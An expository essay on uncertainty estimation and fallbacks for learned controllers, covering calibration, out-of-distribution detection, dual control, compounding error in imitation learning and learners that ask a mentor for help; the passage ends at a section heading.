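# Why uncertainty estimation matters when a learned controller cannot be trained on every state

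## The argument and its premises

A controller is a rule that maps the current situation of a machine to an action. Autopilots, robot arms and driverless cars all have one. A common teaching example is a cart on a track with a pole balanced upright on it. The state describes the situation at any moment with four numbers: the pole's angle, the speed at which that angle is changing, the cart's position and the cart's speed. The action is a single number, the force that pushes the cart one way or the other. The state space is the set of all combinations of values that the four state numbers could take, including many in which the pole is already falling.

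Balancing a pole on a cart is easy, but *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996) sets a harder task. The cart must also reach a target position as fast as possible, and dropping the pole ends the run and adds a penalty of one million. Moving fast requires letting the pole lean, which risks dropping it.

An engineer can write the rule for such a cart by hand. A program can instead learn a controller, or policy, from data, either by fitting it to recordings of the task or by trial and error. The data cover only part of the state space. Suppose that in every recording the pole stays within a few degrees of upright. At a lean of thirty degrees the controller will still output some force, because a fitted function returns an output for any input, but no recording shows what that force should be. Schneider had factories in mind, where operators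 who run a production line conservatively collect plenty of data about a small region of its possible settings and almost none about the faster settings that management would like to try.

One proposed remedy is to have the controller estimate its own uncertainty and to switch to a fallback wherever that estimate is high. The fallback can be a simpler controller, a safe stop or a person. The argument for this design has five premises.

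1. In use, the controller will meet states that its training data did not cover.
2. In some of those states it will choose badly, and its ordinary output will give no sign of it.
3. Some of those bad choices are costly or impossible to undo.
4. For those states there is a fallback that does better.
5. Some estimate can tell those states from the rest, early enough for the fallback to act.

If all five premises hold, a machine that has such an estimate and can switch to the fallback will avoid harm that the learned controller alone would cause. The conclusion fails if any one of them is false. If mechanical stops keep the pole within the few degrees that the recordings cover, no warning is needed. If the output turned erratic wherever it was wrong, a simple check on the output would be enough. If dropping the pole did no harm, it would be sensible to drop it and learn from that, and Schneider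 concedes that simpler, more aggressive methods would probably do better where there are no disasters to avoid. If nothing can rescue a pole at thirty degrees, a warning at that angle cannot prevent the crash. An alarm is also useless if it sounds at every sway, or if it sounds at thirty degrees when the last recoverable angle was fifteen.

The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Evidence on whether training leaves gaps comes partly from mathematics, which can address the number of possible states and how small mistakes carry a machine away from familiar ones, and partly from the logs of machines in use. Researchers can test for silent errors by feeding unfamiliar inputs to trained models. How much harm an error does depends on the application, and accident records are better evidence of this than machine-learning experiments. A warning system needs trials that count its misses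 and false alarms and measure how many seconds of notice it gives.

The fallback should be compared with the learned controller in the states that trigger the alarm. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, called joining monitors to fallbacks in complex machines "broadly understudied". They point out that a robot must always do something, even during an alarm. Their example is a delivery drone whose object detector has been flagged as unreliable. The drone ought to land, but landing with limited sensing could put it on a busy road.

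### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains the standard distinction by comparing two questions, whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might answer fifty-fifty to both. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, which a dictionary would fix. The coin toss involves aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself and can't be removed by looking up the answer.

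For the cart, random gusts of wind cause aleatoric uncertainty, because even a million recordings in the same wind would not make the next gust more predictable. Uncertainty about the right force at a lean of thirty degrees is epistemic if no recording includes that lean. Only epistemic uncertainty indicates a gap in training, so an alarm that responded to total uncertainty would hand over control on every gusty day, in states that the data cover thoroughly.

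A single probability cannot distinguish randomness from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about which nothing is known. Averaging over the possibilities gives a probability of one half for heads in both cases. They grant that the difference may not matter to an agent that has to commit to an answer. It matters when the agent can decline or delay, and a fallback gives a controller that option.

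The distinction between chance and missing knowledge depends on what the model observes. If the cart has a wind sensor, the model can learn to predict some of the variation that would otherwise look random. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more data would remove, but this definition doesn't specify which data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a minimal example with two regions. All the training data come from region A, where every outcome is a fair coin flip. In region B, a hidden bit fixes the outcome. Data from A carry no information about that bit, so the uncertainty about B stays at exactly one bit however many samples come from A, while a single observation in B removes it.

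The problem is less severe with a real cart than in this example, because the physics at five degrees reveals something about the physics at thirty. But a high epistemic estimate still means that data are missing for that particular state, and another million recordings of a nearly upright pole may do little to reduce the uncertainty there.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more meanings than two words can cover. They would start from the decision and define the uncertainty in a set of beliefs as the expected loss of the best action under those beliefs. This definition suits the present argument. Doubt about whether the pole will lean by one degree or two is harmless if the same push is right in both cases, while a smaller doubt about whether the pole is still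 recoverable could justify handing over control at once.

### Calibration

A confidence estimate can be accurate on average and still be unhelpful. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) gives the usual definition of calibration for a robot. Let *C* be the robot's reported confidence, and let *Y* equal 1 if it completes the task. The robot is calibrated if P(*Y* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c* for every *c*, so it succeeds in 80% of the runs for which it reports 80% confidence.

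A robot that succeeds in 58% of its runs and reports a 58% chance of success every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate is useless for deciding when to switch because it never changes. The fifth premise therefore also requires discrimination, which means that failing runs must score lower than succeeding ones.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested whether confidence distinguishes failed runs from successful ones in OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. OpenVLA assigns a probability to each movement it selects, and these probabilities make a natural confidence score. The model succeeded in 58 of 100 simulated test set-ups. The probability that a failed run had lower confidence than a successful one was 0.4485, no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This result covers one model in one simulator, but it is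 a clear example of failures that the confidence score did not reveal.

Zollo and Zemel's explanation is that the probability concerns the next movement, and the model can assign a high probability to that movement even after the robot has ruined the task. In their simulations, the calibration of OpenVLA improved until about halfway through a run, then levelled off or got worse. They also show how much timing matters. In one run, where the instruction was to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence dropped between 20% and 40% of the way through, before the gripper touched the bottle, and the robot later knocked it over. Stopping at the 40% mark would have prevented this, but in another of their examples the same rule would have interrupted a run that ended well.

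Neural networks differ in how prone they are to silent error, though. Many earlier studies found that image classifiers were overconfident, especially on unfamiliar images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that newer image models tend to be underconfident on familiar data, and that their calibration degrades much less when the images change. The second premise therefore needs to be checked for each model rather than inferred from results on older networks.

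### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Engineers often use "out-of-distribution" for any input on which a model fails. Sinha and colleagues separate two ideas that this usage combines. A distribution shift is a difference between the overall mix of cases in training and the mix in use, as when a drone that learned from daytime images flies at night. Functional uncertainty is doubt about whether a particular model's output for a given input is reliable.

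A change in the mix of states and a failure of the controller can occur independently. If a cart is moved to a slightly rougher track, the mix changes, but the controller may still handle nearly all the states. On the original track, with the same mix as before, one run in ten thousand may start with the cart against the end of the track. That state is an ordinary part of the task, but a finite set of recordings may contain it once or never, so the controller may handle it badly. Statistics about the mix will not reveal this problem, because the mix has not changed.

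Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, quantify the difference between unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions. Their image classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness and to 37.9% when they quadrupled it. The images don't stop being familiar at any obvious point on that scale. A monitor that rejected everything at double brightness would reject about four correct predictions for each wrong one, and it would still accept the errors on ordinary images. The first mistake makes a machine less available, and the second makes it less safe. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, whatever the inputs look like.

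Designers of monitors still rely on familiarity because measuring it requires no examples of failure. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that, at a given stage of a task, a robot is more likely to succeed the better the successful demonstrations cover its present situation. The stage matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that learned by imitating those demonstrations, but it is still an assumption, and the fifth premise holds only to the extent that unfamiliarity is linked to error in the particular robot being monitored.

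### Caution and probing

The idea of a controller that accounts for uncertainty about the system it controls goes back to 1960, when Alexander Feldbaum began to publish on what he called dual control. A controller of a poorly understood machine must both steer it and learn how it responds, and these tasks can conflict. Schneider lists three parts of such a controller's decision: a deterministic part that assumes the model is correct, a cautionary part that accounts for uncertainty in the model, and a probing part that accepts some immediate loss to get better data.

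Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through about the smallest possible case. A system has a single state *x*, which the controller should bring to zero. A push *u* moves it to *ax* + *bu*, plus noise. The controller knows *a*, but for *b*, the effect of a push, it has only an estimate with mean μ and variance σ². Pushing costs *U* times the square of the push. Treating the estimate as the truth gives

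*u* = −*a*μ*x* / (*U* + μ²),

and minimising the expected cost of the next step, with the doubt included, gives

*u* = −*a*μ*x* / (*U* + μ² + σ²).

The second rule is cautious because its denominator includes the variance. When *a*, μ and *U* all equal 1 and the state is 10, the first rule gives a control input of −5 regardless of the variance, while the second gives −1 when σ² = 8.

As σ² grows, a cautious controller's push shrinks towards zero. Such a small push reveals almost nothing about *b*, so σ² stays where it was. The system then neither acts nor learns, which control theorists call the turn-off phenomenon. The controller can avoid this by probing, which means pushing in order to learn about *b*. When Klenske and Hennig let the controller plan two steps ahead in an example of this kind, the best first push was nonzero, in either direction, because the information gained justified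 some movement.

Exact solutions are out of reach for most systems, so researchers turned to studying when probing has no benefit, as *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts. Some systems can be solved exactly. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives an explicit solution for a class of linear systems with one input. The resulting controller adds random perturbations to the control input until it has enough data, then relies on its model.

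The argument for fallbacks includes caution in unfamiliar states but mostly leaves out probing them. A machine that hands over control in every unfamiliar state gathers no experience of its own there, so the state stays unfamiliar unless someone records what the fallback did and trains the machine on it.

### Other responses to the same problem

Broader training could weaken the first two premises. Sinha and colleagues report that larger models with larger and more varied training data have often brought the biggest gains under changed conditions. Zollo and Zemel say that current vision-language-action models generalise across settings, tasks and robot bodies to a degree that earlier systems never reached. If this trend continues, the states in which a controller is wrong will become rarer. Huang and colleagues note that these models still fail when objects and scenes change, so for now there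 are still failures for a monitor to catch, though whether catching them is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each failure.

Hard limits on actions do not require an uncertainty estimate. The cart's physics fits in a few equations, so an engineer can work out the set of states from which some force can still keep the pole from falling, and have a filter block any action that would leave that set. For the cart, this filter is probably a better solution than uncertainty estimation. Sinha and colleagues observe that such filters suit settings where the designer knows the dynamics and can measure the state. Neither condition holds for a robot that works from camera images in an unfamiliar kitchen.

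The third response is to restrict where the machine may operate. Carmakers and aviation regulators call the conditions of weather, place and time of day for which a system was designed its operational design domain. Such a restriction is easy to state and, for things like position and speed, easy to check. But engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study of software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A model can also fail well inside the permitted domain. They therefore propose separate checks on whether the conditions are permitted, whether the image resembles the training data, and whether the model's own behaviour looks abnormal.

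## Mathematical results on why training leaves gaps

### Counting the states

Four numbers describe the state of the cart and pole. If an engineer divides the range of each into ten levels, the state space becomes a grid of 10⁴ cells, and a program that tried one cell a second would finish in under three hours. A robot with twelve joints needs 24 numbers, a position and a speed for each joint, so the same division gives 10²⁴ cells. Even at a million cells a second, visiting them all would take about 32 billion years.

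The number of samples needed to have one within a distance δ of every point in the state space grows roughly as (1/δ)^d, where *d* is the number of state variables. Because this growth is exponential in *d*, faster computers and larger fleets of robots let training cover only a few more variables.

A learner does not need a sample in every cell if the right action changes smoothly from one cell to the next. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers error that shrinks as *n*^(−*s*/*k*), where *n* is the number of recordings, *k* the number of variables and *s* a measure of smoothness. Smoothness greatly reduces the data needed to reach a given error, but that amount still grows exponentially with the number of variables. For *s* = 2, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data with four variables and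 10¹² times as much with 24.

A working machine visits only a small part of its state space. The joints of a walking robot, for example, move together in a repeating pattern, so nearly all of the 10²⁴ combinations never occur. If the recordings cover that pattern densely, the gaps elsewhere may not matter.

This would settle the question for a program that sorts photographs, because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next. But a controller's action helps determine the next state. A slightly wrong push leaves the cart in a slightly unusual position, where the controller has less training data and may make a larger mistake.

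### How small mistakes compound

In imitation learning, a controller learns to copy an expert from recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the controller's loss can grow with the square of the length of the task.

Suppose the controller disagrees with the expert on a fraction *e* of steps, measured in the states that the expert visits. A run lasts *H* steps, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the controller stays in states that the expert would also have reached, so the chance of any mistake during the run is at most *eH*. After a mistake, it may reach states that no recording covers. In the worst case, it then loses 1 on every remaining step, for a total of at most *H*, so its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at most *eH*².

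For *e* = 0.001 and *H* = 100, the chance of a mistake is at most 10% and the loss is at most 100, so the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the expected loss would be 0.1. If the run is ten times longer and the error rate stays the same, the bound rises to 1,000, which is the loss from failing on every step, so it guarantees nothing even though the controller copies the expert correctly 99.9% of the time.

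Real problems can come close to this bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own last prediction as input. For the same error rate and length, the formula for that example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes per run, 47 times as many as the program would make at its training error rate.

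Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The first controller learns from the expert's recordings. It then runs, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The program adds these labeled states to the data, trains a new controller on all the data, and repeats the process with the new controller.

To see why this helps, suppose the controller acts for the first few steps of a run and the expert takes over for the rest. Letting the controller act for one more step adds cost only if it errs on that step. Let *u* be the most that one error can add to the total cost when the expert handles everything afterwards. Adding up all *H* steps gives a bound of *ueH*, where *e* is now the error rate in the states that the controller itself reaches. If the expert can recover from any error at a cost of one unit, the bound for the example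 above is 0.1. But *u* can be as large as *H* when an error is irreversible, as it is once the pole has leaned too far to be caught, and DAgger's bound is then no better than that of ordinary imitation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were all alike and contained almost no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of training in each, the kart never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the imitating controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed how to get free from right beside one. Being next to an obstacle is ordinary in the game, but more recordings of the expert would not have covered it.

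DAgger needs an expert available throughout training, and it requires letting a partly trained controller make mistakes. Those mistakes do little harm in a game but may be expensive or dangerous on a real machine.

### Milder results for discrete actions

When the controller chooses among separate actions, such as button presses in a game, the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) keeps the assumption that one mistake can ruin the rest of a run, but shows that the chance of a mistake need not grow with the length of the run.

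Their analysis considers whole runs instead of single steps. A candidate rule that would depart from the expert somewhere in 1% of runs is unlikely to match several hundred recorded runs from start to finish, whether each has ten steps or a thousand, so training will probably reject it. With *n* recorded runs, the chance that the chosen rule ever departs from the expert falls as 1/*n*, with no factor of *H*. The reward lost relative to the expert is then proportional to *H*, or independent of *H* if the total reward for a run has a fixed cap. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the same conditions, no method in which the expert labels the learner's states can guarantee better results on all problems.

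The conditions are that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the same rule applies at every step, and that the learner can represent the expert's rule. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with *H*². In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *Beamrider*, the gap between learner and expert did not widen as runs got longer. The walking robot's actions are continuous, a case the theory covers less well.

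A controller can match a button press exactly, but not a continuous action such as a force. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that sees *n* exact samples of an unknown curve. It can reduce its typical error to about 1/*n*, but in the worst case its chance of being exactly right at a new point is zero. If every deviation counts as a mistake, then *e* = 1 and the bound of *eH*² is useless. The analysis has to measure how fast a small deviation grows instead.

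### Exponential error with continuous actions

Simchowitz and colleagues found that it can grow exponentially, even in systems that appear easy to control. In their setting, the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action, but the learner does not know it. The learner receives *n* recordings of an expert, each *H* steps long, and can't experiment or ask for more. The expert's rule is smooth and deterministic.

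The systems in the theorem must also be stable in a strong sense, both with no control and under the expert's control. If two copies of a system start in different states, or receive different pushes, the effect of the difference must shrink by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, less than half of the effect of a push remains after seven steps. A pendulum that hangs down and loses energy to friction settles in roughly this way, but a pole balanced upright does not.

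Even so, in some families of such systems, a learner can copy the expert's actions to within a small error ε on the states the expert visits, but for some member of the family its cost over H steps is at least proportional to 1.05^H × ε. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how sharply the learned rule is allowed to bend. The result covers every method that learns from the recordings alone and returns a smooth rule, either deterministic or with random noise whose distribution is the same in every state, and it holds even if the learner is told the costs.

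The proof uses two systems that the recordings cannot tell apart. With one choice of constants, the state is a pair of numbers *x* and *y*, and without control they change as follows:

- System A: next *x* = 1.4*x* + 0.6*y*, and next *y* = −0.6*x* + 0.2*y*.
- System B: next *x* = −0.9*x* + 0.6*y*, and next *y* = 0.2*y*.

Left alone, both settle to zero. In system A this happens because a positive *x* drives *y* down, which in turn pulls *x* back.

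Near zero, all the recordings have *x* = 0. Either system would then move *x* by 0.6*y*, and the expert for either system cancels this with a push of −0.6*y*. So *x* stays at zero, *y* shrinks in the same way in both systems, and the recordings from A and B are identical. In system A, the effect of *y* on *x* was pulling *x* back, and a learner that copies the push of −0.6*y* removes that effect.

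The learner must also respond when *x* is not zero, and no recording shows how. Suppose it adds a push of *a* times *x*. Each step then multiplies *x* by 1.4 + *a* in system A and by *a* − 0.9 in system B. A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. That range is 2 wide and the two multipliers always differ by 2.3, so no value of *a* puts both in it. The best compromise is *a* = −0.25, which makes a deviation grow in size by 15% per step in either system, or more than a millionfold in 100 steps.

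To move *x* away from zero, half of the runs start in another region, where the expert follows a curved rule that the learner can only estimate. The small error in that estimate leaves *x* slightly off zero, which starts the growth. Any smooth rule is nearly a straight line close to zero, so smoothness commits the learner to roughly one value of *a*.

Simchowitz and colleagues trained several kinds of controller on a system built this way. As training went on, the controllers' error on held-out expert data fell, but they performed worse in actual runs. Over long runs, random pushes did better than every learned controller, because the system is stable and random pushes do not build on one another.

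Simchowitz and colleagues proved a stronger result for systems that are unstable without control. The expert still stabilises the system, but the learner's cost can be as large as a constant times 2^H × ε, up to a fixed maximum. At that rate, an error of one part in a million grows to full size in about 20 steps. The result holds for any learned rule, including one that is random, has sudden jumps or uses the entire history of the run. The proof requires a state with many variables, at least 43 for a run of 100 steps, so it does not apply to the pole on the cart. For a simple unstable system with one variable, they found several strategies that keep the error under control.

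### What weakens the exponential result

These lower bounds all apply to the worst member of a constructed family, and they assume the learner doesn't know the physics. An engineer who has the cart's equations can rule out every controller that would make the cart unstable. Robots that learn by imitation also work far better than a factor of 2^H would suggest, and researchers have partly explained why.

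The most direct remedy is better recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out at every step, the error of plain imitation grows only in proportion to *H*, even when the system is unstable without control. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give a practical way to get such data. In some demonstrations, the machine adds random noise to the expert's commands before carrying them out, but records the commands the expert intended. In the example above, the noise would knock *x* off zero, and the recording would show the expert's correction, −1.4*x* in system A or 0.9*x* in system B, which was missing from the original recordings.

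The noise needs to cover only a narrow band around the expert's path, far less than the 10²⁴ cells of the counting argument. Zhang and colleagues found that adding noise matched more elaborate methods such as DAgger on a simulated running robot, with all the data collected in a single round. It requires new demonstrations from an expert who can cope with the disturbances. If every demonstration is noisy, the learner can pick up a lasting error, so some must be recorded without noise.

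Action chunking changes how the controller acts and leaves the training data unchanged. The controller predicts a short sequence of actions and carries them out before observing the state again. During that sequence it can't overreact to a deviation, and a stable system will shrink the deviation in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues proved that in systems that are stable without control, long enough chunks keep the error in use within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the run. The chunks can be fairly short, since the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability. In a robot arm, the stability usually comes from a simpler low-level controller that holds the arm at the commanded position. Zhang and colleagues also warn that chunking is "not a silver bullet". It is poorly suited to unstable tasks such as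 balancing a pole, where deviations grow between observations.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which deviations need not fade. Over *H* steps in such systems, chunks of *k* actions reduce the worst-case factor from 2^*H* to about (*k* + 1)^(*H*/*k*), provided that the controller predicts the whole chunk accurately. For 100 steps and chunks of 20, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to about 4 million, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee. The paper proves the same bound for a controller that observes every step but acts on its observation from *k* steps earlier. An older observation comes from a point where less error had built up, so it is more likely to resemble the training data.

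On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, a controller that chose one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of runs, compared with 89.2% with chunks of actions and 94.0% with a delay. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, it succeeded in 28.0% of runs, compared with 75.2% with chunks and 51.6% with a delay. Reduced compounding error explains only part of these gains. Human demonstrators also tend to pause before they change direction, for example after reaching for a drawer handle, and a controller that receives only the current observation has no way to determine how long the pause has lasted. Lazzati and colleagues also found that chunking has some of the benefits of an ensemble, because the controller learns to predict each action from several different earlier moments.

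Another way around the theorem is to use randomness that varies with the state. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise in stages, can do this. Suppose the controller in the two-system example picks randomly between the two experts' corrections on each step. Half the time it picks the right one and *x* returns to zero. Otherwise the deviation grows by a factor of 2.3. After ten steps only one run in 1,024 is still off course, but its deviation is about 4,000 times its starting size. If the machine can kill someone, that may be no improvement on many slightly bad runs. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies did better than plain imitation, and chunking improved them further. They call this evidence preliminary, and they proved that for a broad class of randomised rules some compounding remains, concentrated in rare runs.

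### Testing has the same limit

A machine can pass many tests and still have gaps. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^n, which drops below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. A perfect record over *n* trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For a robot arm that has completed 100 trials without a failure, this upper bound is about 3%.

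The same arithmetic applies to training data. One run in ten thousand starts with the cart against the end of its track, so a set of 1,000 recordings has a 90% chance of containing no example. A test of another 1,000 runs will probably contain none either, and the engineers will see no failures.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths occur, estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

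At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the 3/*n* rule, their true death rate could still have been about 200 times that of human drivers. RAND, the research organisation that published the study, said in its announcement, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. That is right for deaths but too strong for injuries, which are about 70 times as common. Roughly 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

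Larger fleets shorten the testing time in proportion to their size. But the calculation assumes that the test miles resemble the miles driven later and that the controller doesn't change. Software updates and new cities weaken these assumptions.

Together these results strongly support the first premise, that a controller will meet states its training did not cover, at least for machines with many variables and long tasks. They support only part of the second premise. Because errors compound, a controller that copies its expert almost perfectly in training can still choose badly in use, but the theorems give little indication of how often this happens.

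These results also do not settle whether a controller can detect that a state is unfamiliar. Detection would be easy in the two-system example, because every recording near zero has *x* = 0, so any other value there would be a warning. Switching the controller off would then let either system settle by itself, preventing the exponential growth. For a robot with 24 variables or a camera, recognising an unfamiliar state is much harder, and switching off may not be safe.

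## Mathematical results on asking for help and holding back

### Learning to say "I don't know"

Switching a controller off in an unfamiliar state is one way of declining to answer. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied the general question of how often a learner must decline to answer if it is never allowed to be wrong.

Their learner predicts the output of an unknown rule, starting with a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. At each step it receives an input, which may be the hardest one available, and must either answer within a set tolerance or say "I don't know". A run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must stay below a set limit. Each time the learner declines to answer, it observes the output, sometimes with noise. Its performance is measured by how many times it says "I don't know" in the worst case.

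One example is a bar with a group of regulars. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who the instigator and peacemaker are, and wants to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner keeps every pair that fits the evenings so far. If all the remaining pairs lead to the same prediction for tonight, it makes that prediction. Otherwise, it outputs "I don't know" and observes what happens, which rules out at least one pair. It can therefore output "I don't know" at most 89 times. A learner that memorised each guest list separately might have to do so for all 1,024 of them.

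An ensemble roughly imitates this method. Engineers train several models separately on the same task and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. In the bar example, agreement proves the prediction right because the learner has checked every rule that fits. An ensemble of five neural networks covers only a tiny sample of the rules that fit its training data, so all five can agree and still be wrong.

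A learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" many times. To estimate a coin's chance of heads to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, it has to say so before each of 738 tosses, by the formula that Li and colleagues use. For some kinds of rule the number is far higher. Suppose a machine is safe to start only when every switch in some unknown subset of 40 switches is on. A learner that is allowed mistakes can guess "unsafe" whenever it is unsure and will be wrong at most 41 times, while one that is not allowed any could need to say "I don't know" something like a million times.

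Li and colleagues were concerned with exploration, where not knowing something is a reason to try it. In their main example, a traveller knows a route that costs 13. Another route costs 12 but includes a kind of road that the traveller has never used. A learner that fits a plausible estimate to its data predicts a cost of 14 for the second route, so it always takes the first. A learner that recognises the cost as unknown provisionally assumes that the new road costs nothing, tries it, and discovers the cheaper route. This works well when the worst outcome is an expensive trip, but a surgical robot should not assume that an unfamiliar cut is harmless in order to try it.

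### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace trial and error with asking for help. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error.

In this model, the payoff of an action is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over a run is the probability of surviving the whole run, and the learner's objective is to make this product large. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

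The learner has a mentor who follows a fixed rule. When the learner asks for help, the mentor shows it what to do in the current state, and the learner does it. Regret is the mentor's probability of surviving the run minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as runs get longer. They also want the learner to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks for help also approaches zero.

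For the learner to act alone at all, an answer in one state has to be of some use in another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalisation. Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the payoff of action *a* in state *x*, and let π(*x*) be the mentor's action there. For some constant *L* and every pair of states *x* and *x*′,

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the states. So if the learner is in *x* and copies what the mentor did in *x*′, it gives up at most *L* times the distance in safety.

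Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe, *L* is 0.1, and the nearest state in which the learner has asked for help is always 0.01 away. Copying the mentor's action from that state can lower the probability of surviving each step by up to 0.001, so the probability of surviving 1,000 steps may be only 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the distance is 0.0001, the loss per step is at most 0.00001, and the learner survives 1,000 steps with a probability of about 99%. But the cart has four state variables, so covering the same region at that spacing would take about 100 million times as many questions.

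The 37% chance of survival applies when the copied action is as bad as possible on every step. If the copied action differed from the mentor's on only one step in 100, the learner would take the loss ten times in 1,000 steps and have about a 99% chance of surviving, even at the larger distance. A learner can therefore stay safe either by making few mistakes or by keeping each one small.

Local generalisation alone isn't enough to keep a learner safe if it rarely asks for help. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which the learner asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to survive and the learner is almost certain not to. This holds even if the states are drawn uniformly at random from the interval between 0 and 1, and even if the learner knows *L* and the whole sequence of states in advance.

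The proof uses many small independent problems. Suppose the learner may ask 1,000 questions in a run of a million steps. The interval is divided into 30,000 sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each one. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it carries a risk of one in 60,000 for *L* = 1. A question reveals the safe action only for the section in which the learner asks it, so the learner must guess in at least 29,000 sections. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only one in 120,000, but about half of the guesses are wrong, so over a million steps the learner's probability of survival falls to about 2%.

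The positive theorem excludes unusual mentors such as those whose rules depend on 30,000 coin tosses. It requires the learner to know a class of rules that contains the mentor's, and it limits how flexible that class can be. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of states on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "push right if the lean exceeds some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold gives "yes" for a smaller lean and "no" for a larger one. The class of coin-toss rules has a VC dimension of 30,000.

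With Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero if the policy class has finite VC dimension and the states aren't concentrated on a few points. If an adversary picks the states, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. Both results require local generalisation.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step it picks a rule at random, favouring those with high weights. If the mentor has recommended the rule's proposed action in some nearby state, the algorithm takes that action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then to keep correcting the weights. The weights make mistakes rare, and checking for a nearby state where the mentor recommended the same action limits the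 harm from each mistake.

### When actions have lasting effects

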